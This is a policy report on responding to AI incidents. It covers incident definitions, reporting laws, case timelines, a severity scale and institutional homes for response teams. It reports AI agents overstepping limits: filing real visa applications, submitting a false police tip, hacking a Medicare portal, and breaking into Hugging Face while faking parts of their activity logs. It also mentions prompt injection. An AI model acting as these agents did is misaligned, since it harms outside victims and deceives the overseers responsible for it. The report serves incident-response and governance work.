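# Rapid Response to AI Incidents: Teams, Access, Verification and the Technologies to Fund

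## What counts as an AI incident, and what a response has to achieve

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, someone misuses or attacks the system, or the system acts outside the limits its operator authorised. Incident response means stopping the damage, preserving the evidence, finding out what happened and showing that the fix works. Companies and governments have long done this for computer break-ins, and most of AI incident response borrows from that practice.

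Efforts to adapt incident response to AI are recent. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work AI into existing response practice, including the "fly-away kits" of equipment that response teams carry to a site. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gave NIST's first outline of the problem at a workshop in May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Most organisations that only use AI are further behind. In October, Hengesbaugh (2026) observed in *Thought for the week* that many had a tested plan for ransomware or stolen data, but not many had updated it for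 AI.

### The basic vocabulary

One episode from 2026 can introduce most of the terms. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and used the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

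The *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies publish their models' weights for download, and these models are called *open-weight*.

An *agent* is a model together with software that gives it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The *test environment* is the set of machines, accounts and dummy websites where an agent works during training or evaluation. It is supposed to keep the agent's mistakes from affecting the outside world, but it failed to do so in the visa case. The *transcript* is the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, messages and tool use, and investigators usually want it first.

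A *developer* trains the model, and a *deployer* puts it into use, as Air Canada did with the chatbot on its website. In official texts, "operator" covers whoever is running the agent at the time, which during a test is often the developer.

### Four kinds of incident

Raunak and Cihon began by separating attacks on AI systems from incidents in which an AI system's use or failure causes harm. Splitting the second category gives four kinds of incident that responders have reason to tell apart.

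*Misuse* is the use of a working AI system to cause harm. For example, a state's hackers might run an offensive operation through several accounts with an AI provider. An *attack on an AI system* is an attempt to steal it, corrupt it or turn it against its users. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys it (a prompt injection). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a catalogued flaw from 2025 that affects the data an agent handles.

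A *malfunction* is a failure that nobody caused on purpose. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. A *control incident* occurs when an agent breaks the limits its operator set without anyone directing it to, as with the visa applications.

An event can be more than one kind of incident. When OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary break-in for the victim. Definitions also differ on harm. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose terms much of the field borrows, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurred. Twenty unprocessed forms barely qualify under that test but easily meet the newer American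 definition.

### The US definitions of October 2026

The American definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The definitions use "super intelligence" (SI), the government's current term for advanced AI. An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight.

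"Implicit" in that definition means that filing a real visa application can count as an incident even if nobody wrote down "do not file real visa applications." "Significant" is vaguer, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. An event can meet the definition even if nobody outside the company felt its effects, although such effects bear on how severe it is.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent tries to reach an outside server and a network filter happens to stop it. The developer can still learn something from the attempt about the agent and about how much depends on that filter. Hoefer argues for collecting near-misses because many of them together can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than just what failed once in an accident.

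The agencies exclude actions that a hostile prompt caused. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor is acting on instructions. The distinction is sensible because the two cases require different responses. After an injection, responders look for the attacker and close the channel through which the instruction came. After a control incident there is no attacker, so they examine the model's training and the limits around it. In the first hours, however, nobody may know whether there was a hostile instruction, and only the transcript can settle it. Responders therefore often have to act before they know which kind of incident it is.

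The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cyber incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

### Five stages, and three jobs that people confuse

The same publication groups ten voluntary practices into five stages, building on the general cyber-response guidance that NIST (2025) revised. To *prepare*, a developer gives agents only the access their task requires, builds a way to cut them off quickly and runs drills. To *detect*, it watches for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors themselves work. To *respond*, the team collects and analyses evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity. To *recover*, it verifies and strengthens the containment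 before any agent restarts. To *report*, it coordinates with the people affected, notifies the government and shares what it can with the public. The agencies want developers to consult the practices throughout, so the stages are not strictly sequential.

Rapid response, root-cause investigation and routine audit are three different jobs that take place during and around these stages. Rapid response takes hours to days and aims to contain the incident and preserve evidence. In the visa case, that means ending the agent's runs, blocking its route to the live website, saving the transcripts and telling the State Department. Root-cause investigation takes weeks to months. Investigators would ask why the model went looking for the real form instead of reporting that the practice one was broken, and whether training had rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. Answering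 these questions may require training records and repeated experiments. A routine audit is scheduled whether or not anything has gone wrong, and might check whether any of the company's test environments can reach the open internet.

Responders do damage when they confuse these jobs. If a team insists on explaining the behaviour before containing it, the agent keeps running. A team that rushes to contain the agent by wiping the machines destroys evidence investigators will need. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) draws similar boundaries and adds that, unlike the results of ordinary debugging, forensic findings have to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so someone must document who held the evidence and when.

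Containment is also a more modest goal than removing the threat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers much more serious scenarios than the visa forms, treats an out-of-control system as contained if it can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. Removal comes later. For cases where nobody could regain control, the paper turns from response to resilience, meaning preparations that would limit the catastrophe.

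### What an ordinary cyber team would find unfamiliar

In an ordinary intrusion, responders evict the attacker and patch the flaw, which normally leaves the victim's system safer than before. In a control incident, the operator's own AI agent does something it was not permitted to do, using access the operator gave it.

AI incidents can also be hard to reproduce, which engineers like to do before they fix a fault. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs to identical inputs, which makes both testing and investigation harder. Random sampling is one reason. The forensics paper adds that the documents a system retrieves may have changed, the provider may have updated the model, or hidden routing may have sent the request to a different model. Incidents involving agents are even harder to reproduce. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent incident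 as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, under conditions that may never have existed during testing. If nobody recorded that sequence, it may be impossible to recover.

It may not be possible to patch an AI model the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. People can't read a model's weights as they read source code, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often difficult to work out why a particular AI failure occurred. A developer can retrain the model, restrict its tools, filter its outputs or go back to an earlier version, but the same tendency may reappear in a situation that nobody tested.

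Some failures set off no alarm. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose applicants gradually change as the lender enters a new market. The model's decisions get steadily worse, but it still answers every request on time, so every availability dashboard stays green.

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts from everyone at once, but if the weights are public, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. That leaves responders to warn likely targets, watch for misuse and harden defences.

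These differences can be overstated. Pustozerova and colleagues concede that none of the traits they attribute to agents is strictly unique to agents, and they cite evidence that real attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing and stolen passwords to elaborate attacks on models. Cyber teams are therefore still needed, but they have more to cover. For power grids and similar infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) recommends that responders treat prompts, tool permissions and decision authority as part of the incident, along with the model and its data, and have a manual fallback ready. Current practice falls well short of this, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

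### What organisations have done after failures

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find out what actions follow AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries from three public collections (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor), each represented by one news article. A language model extracted every post-incident action reported in each article and found none in 2,803 of them. It then sorted 6,893 of the rest, giving each up to five labels.

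Popchanovska and colleagues based their labels on an MIT list of 23 types of measure, compiled from published frameworks. They added nine types drawn from the articles, for a total of 32 in eight categories. The last four categories in the table are new.

| Category | What a response of this kind looks like |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | A company revises its internal AI charter after a regulator's inquiry |
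| Technical and security | A developer changes a model's safety engineering or content controls |
| Operational process | Microsoft revoked an access token and investigated after its AI researchers exposed internal data |
| Transparency and accountability | Character.AI hired safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| Corrective and restrictive | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
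| Legal, regulatory and enforcement | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Financial, economic and market | Technology companies announced moratoria on selling facial recognition to police |
| Avoidance and denial | A company asserts that it complied with the law and declines to remove the system |

Investigation was the most common response in all three collections, appearing in 2,250 entries, or about a third of those classified. Restrictions on the system or its use appeared in only 20 to 25 per cent of entries, depending on the collection. Courts and regulators were involved in 34 to 45 per cent, and open denial appeared in 3 to 4 per cent.

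Several responses often happen at the same time. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, the Italian authority imposed its order and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring while the inquiry continued. Throughout, OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law.

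The percentages describe only what newspapers print. Lawsuits get more coverage than quiet retraining runs, so the legal share is probably too high and the technical share too low. Silence rarely produces an article, which makes the figure for denial look better than it should. The labels are also rough. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries overlapped by only 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical labels, and the machine's labels were closer to each person's than the two people's were to each other. A more serious problem for judging whether responses are adequate is that Popchanovska and colleagues count an announced action the same as a completed one and do not assess whether any of the actions worked. A third of the entries mention an investigation, but it is unknown how many of those investigations found the cause.

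### Verification and the tools for it

Verification means checking a developer's or a state's claim against evidence that does not rest on its word alone. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot. An outsider could verify the repair by asking the chatbot the bereavement question again, preferably many times and in different words, since its answers can vary and one good answer proves little. The visa case is harder to verify because no outsider can test from a public website whether Anthropic found every stray application, or whether the model would do the same in next month's tests. Verifying either would require the company's records and some reason to believe that they are complete.

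A governance-enabling technology is a tool that helps people check or enforce compliance with a rule about AI. Examples include logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and attestation, in which hardware issues a cryptographically signed statement about the software or model it is running. If a regulator orders a company to stop using a certain model, the regulator has to rely on the company's honesty until someone can check what its machines are running.

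Response teams, access and tools are of little use separately, so money spent on one can be wasted if another is missing. Skilled investigators who arrive at a developer the day after an incident with no right to see the transcripts can only interview staff and read the company's summary. If they get the transcripts, they may have more text than they could read in a year, so they need software to search it. They also need tamper-evident logs to know that nothing is missing, and the developer must have set up those logs before the incident. An attestation is of no use to a team with nobody trained to check it. The access and the tools both have to be in place before the team gets the call.

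## When a response team should be called

A response team can act only on incidents it hears about, and in 2026 most of the news came from outside official channels. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' announcements and firms that AI agents had broken into. GovAI concludes that the reporting laws in force have important gaps.

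### What developers must report

Most of these laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 was the first, and it regulates the companies that build models rather than those that deploy them (MultiState, 2025). Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reporting, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets the deadlines. The White House issued its own reporting demand in October 2026, which covers all AI companies according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting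 after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does a response follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A "critical safety incident": mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus dangerous deception by a model outside a test | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No outside investigation required |
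| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | DIGIT monitors incidents and can enforce the law; no outside investigation required |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Broadly as in California and New York | — | — | Annual audits from 2028, whether or not there has been an incident |
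| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No outside investigation required |
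| White House demand (October 2026) | All AI companies | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately | The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | The company must remedy the harm |

A dash marks a term to check in the statute itself.

As written, the White House demand is the widest and fastest of the five. It was the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), and the visa applications prompted it. Officials called reporting a national security obligation, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and the task force issued it before setting up a process for taking reports. Hoefer notes that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior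 Pentagon official, to design one a few days later.

A developer could meet every deadline in the table without anyone outside the company reading a transcript. Chinese rules are even looser about timing. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a duty on generative AI providers to stop illegal content or misuse "promptly", correct it and inform the authorities, with no set number of hours.

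### Four clocks

A legal deadline usually runs from the day an incident is discovered, which may be months after it occurred. Four dates therefore matter in each case: when the incident occurred, when the developer detected it, when it told the victim, and when it told a government.

| Case (2026) | Occurrence | Detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October, 9 days after detection | Anthropic also told the White House |
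| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Not stated | 8 October | Same notice: the victim was the State Department |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, 54 days later | 10 September, 29 days after that | Same notice, but the prime minister's office heard 9 days later |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. The police called the delay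 in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The Medicare case was a real break-in. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Its dates are in Australian time, which is why some accounts date the breach to 18 June.

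OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of earlier agent runs. It then waited four weeks to tell the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

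A shorter legal deadline for notifying victims would have helped more in Australia than in Philadelphia. A limit of 24 hours after detection would have cut Services Australia's 83-day delay by 28 days and the Philadelphia police's 81-day delay by 8. The rest of each delay passed before the company detected anything, so no reporting deadline could have shortened it. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argues that mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents and near-misses, which Britain plans to legislate for, will have little effect unless companies also monitor what their agents are doing as they run.

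The agency receiving a report can also cause delays. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although its first email had offered a briefing. A government that wants to send a team quickly needs a reporting address that developers know about and a duty officer who answers reports at night.

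### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, physical injury or death. The attack began in an evaluation and injured nobody. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

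Legislators had narrowed the threshold before passing the bill. A California State Assembly committee paper lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The officials' reading is still open to argument. SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking when some of them faked parts of their activity logs. The state would also have had to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to establish from a company's blog post.

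With the reporting threshold this high, the state can't learn much from a lack of reports, which could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, treats the Hugging Face case as evidence that both the American state laws and the EU rules need changing. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but nothing in the EU rules required an independent investigation or obliged OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

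1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Philadelphia, visa, Medicare and Hugging Face cases all began in a developer's own runs, so this matters more than any change to the deadlines.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. This is the recommendation that would turn a report into a call-out.
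4. Require more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to trace an action back to the agent and the company behind it. The Philadelphia tip purported to come from a person, so the police had no reason to call Anthropic.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

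The third recommendation depends on the words "sufficiently serious", so it needs a severity scale before anyone can apply it.

### Notice within 24 hours, built on national security cases

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and Ortega uses it instead of a fixed list of harms. The argument consists of claims that evidence can support. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically able person with no security training find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. The developer would support this claim with test results.

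An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims. If such a person exploited a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it, even if no damage followed. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, then investigate the cause with access to the system and require every relevant developer to strengthen its procedures. Ortega takes these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where regulators already collect reports of precursors to accidents.

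The definition includes near-misses without needing a separate category for them, and it commits the developer in advance to what would count as bad news. But it gives the developer a reason to claim as little as possible, since a vague case is harder to weaken. An agency would have to review the cases and reject any that claim too little, which requires expert staff long before any incident.

Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems and extreme threats, so it would not have covered any of the four 2026 incidents. He acknowledges that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. If Anthropic had claimed in such a case that agents under test could not act on live government websites, the first visa application in May would have contradicted that claim. The 24 hours would have started when Anthropic noticed it.

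### Three objections

Near-misses could produce far more reports than anyone can read. A developer that runs billions of agent tasks may see a network filter block thousands of them, and an agency that receives a separate report on each will soon stop reading them. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the industry's position that managing the risk takes "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Most blocked requests are not actionable. GovAI's first recommendation could therefore overload an agency unless developers report minor near-misses in periodic summaries. Ortega's proposal carries less of this risk because it excludes events with no bearing on national security, but a developer could still argue for weeks about whether an odd result "weakens" a claim. Any 24-hour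 rule therefore has to accept a short, incomplete first notice. Otherwise, developers may hold back until they have a finished account, which is what OpenAI wanted to send Australia.

Candid reporting also creates legal risk. Hoefer observes that a useful report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and ABC News reports that the attack also led to a lawsuit.

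The usual reply is a safe harbour, a promise that a prompt and honest report will not itself bring a penalty. Aviation has worked this way for decades, with NASA collecting confidential safety reports for the regulator. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar voluntary hub for AI, costing $10 million to $25 million a year. The hub would sit at NIST because NIST sets standards and does not punish anyone. It would keep sensitive details confidential, and its form would require as little information as possible.

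The US government took a partial step in November 2026. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site, states that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. However, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, says the discussion was about banks, energy companies and emergency services hit by AI-powered attacks. That would protect victims, so a developer reporting its own agent should not assume that it qualifies. A more immediate problem was that the law behind American cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

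A safe harbour can also be too broad. If it covered the incident as well as the report, a company could escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it. A better version would bar regulators from basing a penalty on the report, preserve the victim's legal claims, and lapse if the report was late or misleading. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since nobody yet knows whether AI companies would report more under such terms.

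Neither proposal answers the objection about coverage well. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law cannot account for agents, because it defines frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training. The damage an agent can do depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model may never see such an incident, in which case a reporting duty that falls only on developers produces no report.

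Matias and Zhang would spread reporting across everyone who builds on, hosts or deploys a model. A full legal duty to report would be a heavy burden for a small company, but an open reporting line would add very little work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among those who can report, and Ortega also accepts that consumers and downstream developers may need a way to do so. Wider reporting helps a response team because the victim of a break-in sometimes notices it before the developer does.

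### A severity scale for calling out a team

The reporting laws mostly sort incidents by the harm already done, but on the first day a duty officer is more likely to know where the agent went and whether it has stopped. Four levels based on those facts would be enough.

| Level | What has happened | Example | Report | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-miss | A safeguard stopped the agent, or the agent broke a limit only inside the developer's own systems | A network filter blocks an agent's attempt to reach an outside server | Monthly summary | Developer |
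| 2. Limited | The agent affected outsiders without breaking in; the activity has stopped and the effects are small | The visa applications; the Philadelphia tip | Victim and government within 72 hours | Developer, after a call with the government's duty officer |
| 3. Serious | The agent gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, hid its actions from the developer, or went further than the developer can establish | The Medicare portal; Hugging Face | Victim and government within 24 hours | **Outside response team** |
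| 4. Emergency | The developer cannot stop the activity, or someone has died or been seriously hurt, or an essential service has failed | An agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps running | Immediately, by telephone | Outside response team and emergency authorities |

The team is called out at Level 3. Two more rules make the scale usable when facts are scarce. If the developer cannot tell which of two levels applies, the higher one applies until it can tell. If the same kind of incident happens again after the developer has said it fixed the problem, the level goes up by one, because the developer was probably wrong about the cause. For misuse and attacks on AI systems, the duty officer can ask the same questions about the human attacker.

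Calling the team out at level 2 would overload it. Suppose it has eight people, each call-out occupies all of them for ten working days, and a working year has 220 days. The team can then handle 22 call-outs a year, if it never trains and no two incidents overlap. One stray form or false tip a week across the industry would mean 52 call-outs. The team might be reading transcripts about a visa form when an agent breaks into a hospital. Developers would also learn that any report brings investigators, and some would describe their incidents more vaguely.

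Setting the threshold at level 4 would repeat California's mistake, since no team would be called for either the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach. Delay in calling a team harms victims. The flaw that OpenAI's agent used on 19 June was still in the Medicare portal when Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September, 88 days later. For the last 34 of those days, OpenAI had a record of the break-in, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Under a level 3 rule, OpenAI would have had to call a team by 13 August, and the team's first job would have been to get the portal's owners to fix the flaw.

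## Where the team sits and who is in charge

A duty to call a response team within 24 hours works only if someone employs the team and it is clear who commands it. Five kinds of organisation could house the team: the developer itself, a government agency, an independent board like those that investigate air crashes, a private firm that an insurer keeps on call, and a coordinating centre like the national teams for cyber emergencies. Several of these have only been proposed for AI, so the ratings below are judgements based mostly on how each kind works in other fields.

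| Home | Speed | Technical access | Legal power | Independence | Public trust | Stage it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Complete | Over its own systems only | None | Low | Containment in the first hours |
| Government agency | Hours with a duty team, otherwise weeks | As much as the law compels | Strongest | From the company, but not from ministers | Varies with the government | Forcing a shutdown or the release of evidence |
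| Investigation board | Hours to arrive, often a year or more to report | High if it can demand evidence | Can compel evidence but not punish | Strongest | High | Root-cause investigation |
| Insurer's response firm | Hours | The client's systems, rarely the model | Contract only | Limited, since the client or its insurer pays | Moderate | Containment and recovery at companies that use AI |
| Coordinating centre | Hours | By agreement | Little of its own | Moderate | High among engineers | Rapid response involving several organisations |

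### What each home can and cannot do

Containment has to begin at the developer, because its staff can stop an agent's run before an outsider could get access. They also know how the test environment works and where the transcripts are. Developers have been much worse at telling others about incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a test, run by an outside lab, in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI did better after the Hugging Face attack, publishing a technical report and letting an outside evaluator investigate. But the investigation required OpenAI's permission, which a company with more to hide could have refused.

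A government agency with the right powers can demand information a company would rather not share, but it has its own conflicts of interest. In the Medicare case, the victim was itself a government agency, which had a flawed portal and was slow to deal with messages sent to its inbox. A team that answered to the same ministers would have had a reason to go easy on it. Companies also tend to say less to an agency that can fine them.

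The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB lets the manufacturer's engineers help gather facts, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but excludes them from the analysis. An AI board could treat a developer's engineers the same way. However, air investigations often take a year or more, by which time a developer may have retired the model, so an AI board would have to publish interim findings. It would also need a secure legal basis. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modeled partly on the NTSB, and dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

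Insurers already send private firms to companies that suffer ordinary computer break-ins. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to AI. Insurers would approve panels of AI response firms in advance, and would encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Requiring the report would give insurers leverage without any new law, because a company would have to produce the evidence to be paid.

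A panel of response firms would work for an airline whose chatbot misleads customers, but probably not for the biggest incidents. Three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers in one morning, far more than the panel could handle. A firm that works for the customer also has no right to inspect the supplier's model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. For loss of control and other society-wide risks, they suggest separate institutions, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with government backing.

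The coordinating centre has the longest history in computing. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to handle early internet threats. DARPA put it inside a federally funded research centre, which works for the government but is not a regulator. The team had basic capabilities within several months. Many countries now have a national CERT. Companies can share secrets more comfortably with such a centre than with an enforcement agency, but they can also refuse to share them.

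A coordinating centre is the best place for an AI response team, provided the law lets the team call on an agency's powers when a developer refuses to cooperate. The developer would start containment, the centre's team would take over the evidence and coordination, and a board would then investigate the root cause. The main drawback of splitting the work is that evidence can be lost at each handover. For a serious incident, the board should therefore send an observer on the first day, even if its own inquiry starts weeks later.

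### The United States

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, proposed almost exactly this in October 2023. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) recommended an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team". Several agencies, led by the Department of Commerce, would sponsor the team, and a federally funded research centre would house it on the CERT model. The team would catalogue incidents, test models and recommend fixes for commercial, government and military systems, so it would handle both open and classified work. The committee wanted it to cover only risks unique to AI and to leave ordinary cyber incidents to existing teams. That division looks harder to maintain after 2026, when the best-known AI incidents were also computer break-ins.

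The AI Action Plan of July 2025 spread the work across existing agencies instead of creating a team. Besides NIST's work on standards and fly-away kits, it directed a revision of CISA's response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI officers. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon planned two sets of guidance. One would update cyber response practice for attacks on AI, and the other would cover misuse and malfunctions, especially those that threaten national security or public safety.

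NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. It listed further work on its general response guidelines, readiness among model developers, monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. Three years after the advisory committee's proposal, NIST still listed "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

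The White House's Super Intelligence Force has more political weight but is not a response team either. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is a vice chair. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That window closes in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects.

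The reporting process that Michael is designing should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). According to EconoTimes, the Force also has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. At its meeting on 12 November, Michael discussed progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, but the Force adopted nothing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could write useful rules, but if it also ran the response team, the team would in effect sit inside the developers again.

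For now, a developer has too many places to report an incident. The October guidance offers channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, while the Force wants to be notified immediately. Hoefer explains that the guidance concentrates on agents that break limits without instruction, while the Force also covers hacks and jailbreaks. An engineer on duty may not know which of these has happened. With one number that reaches every agency, the engineer wouldn't have to guess.

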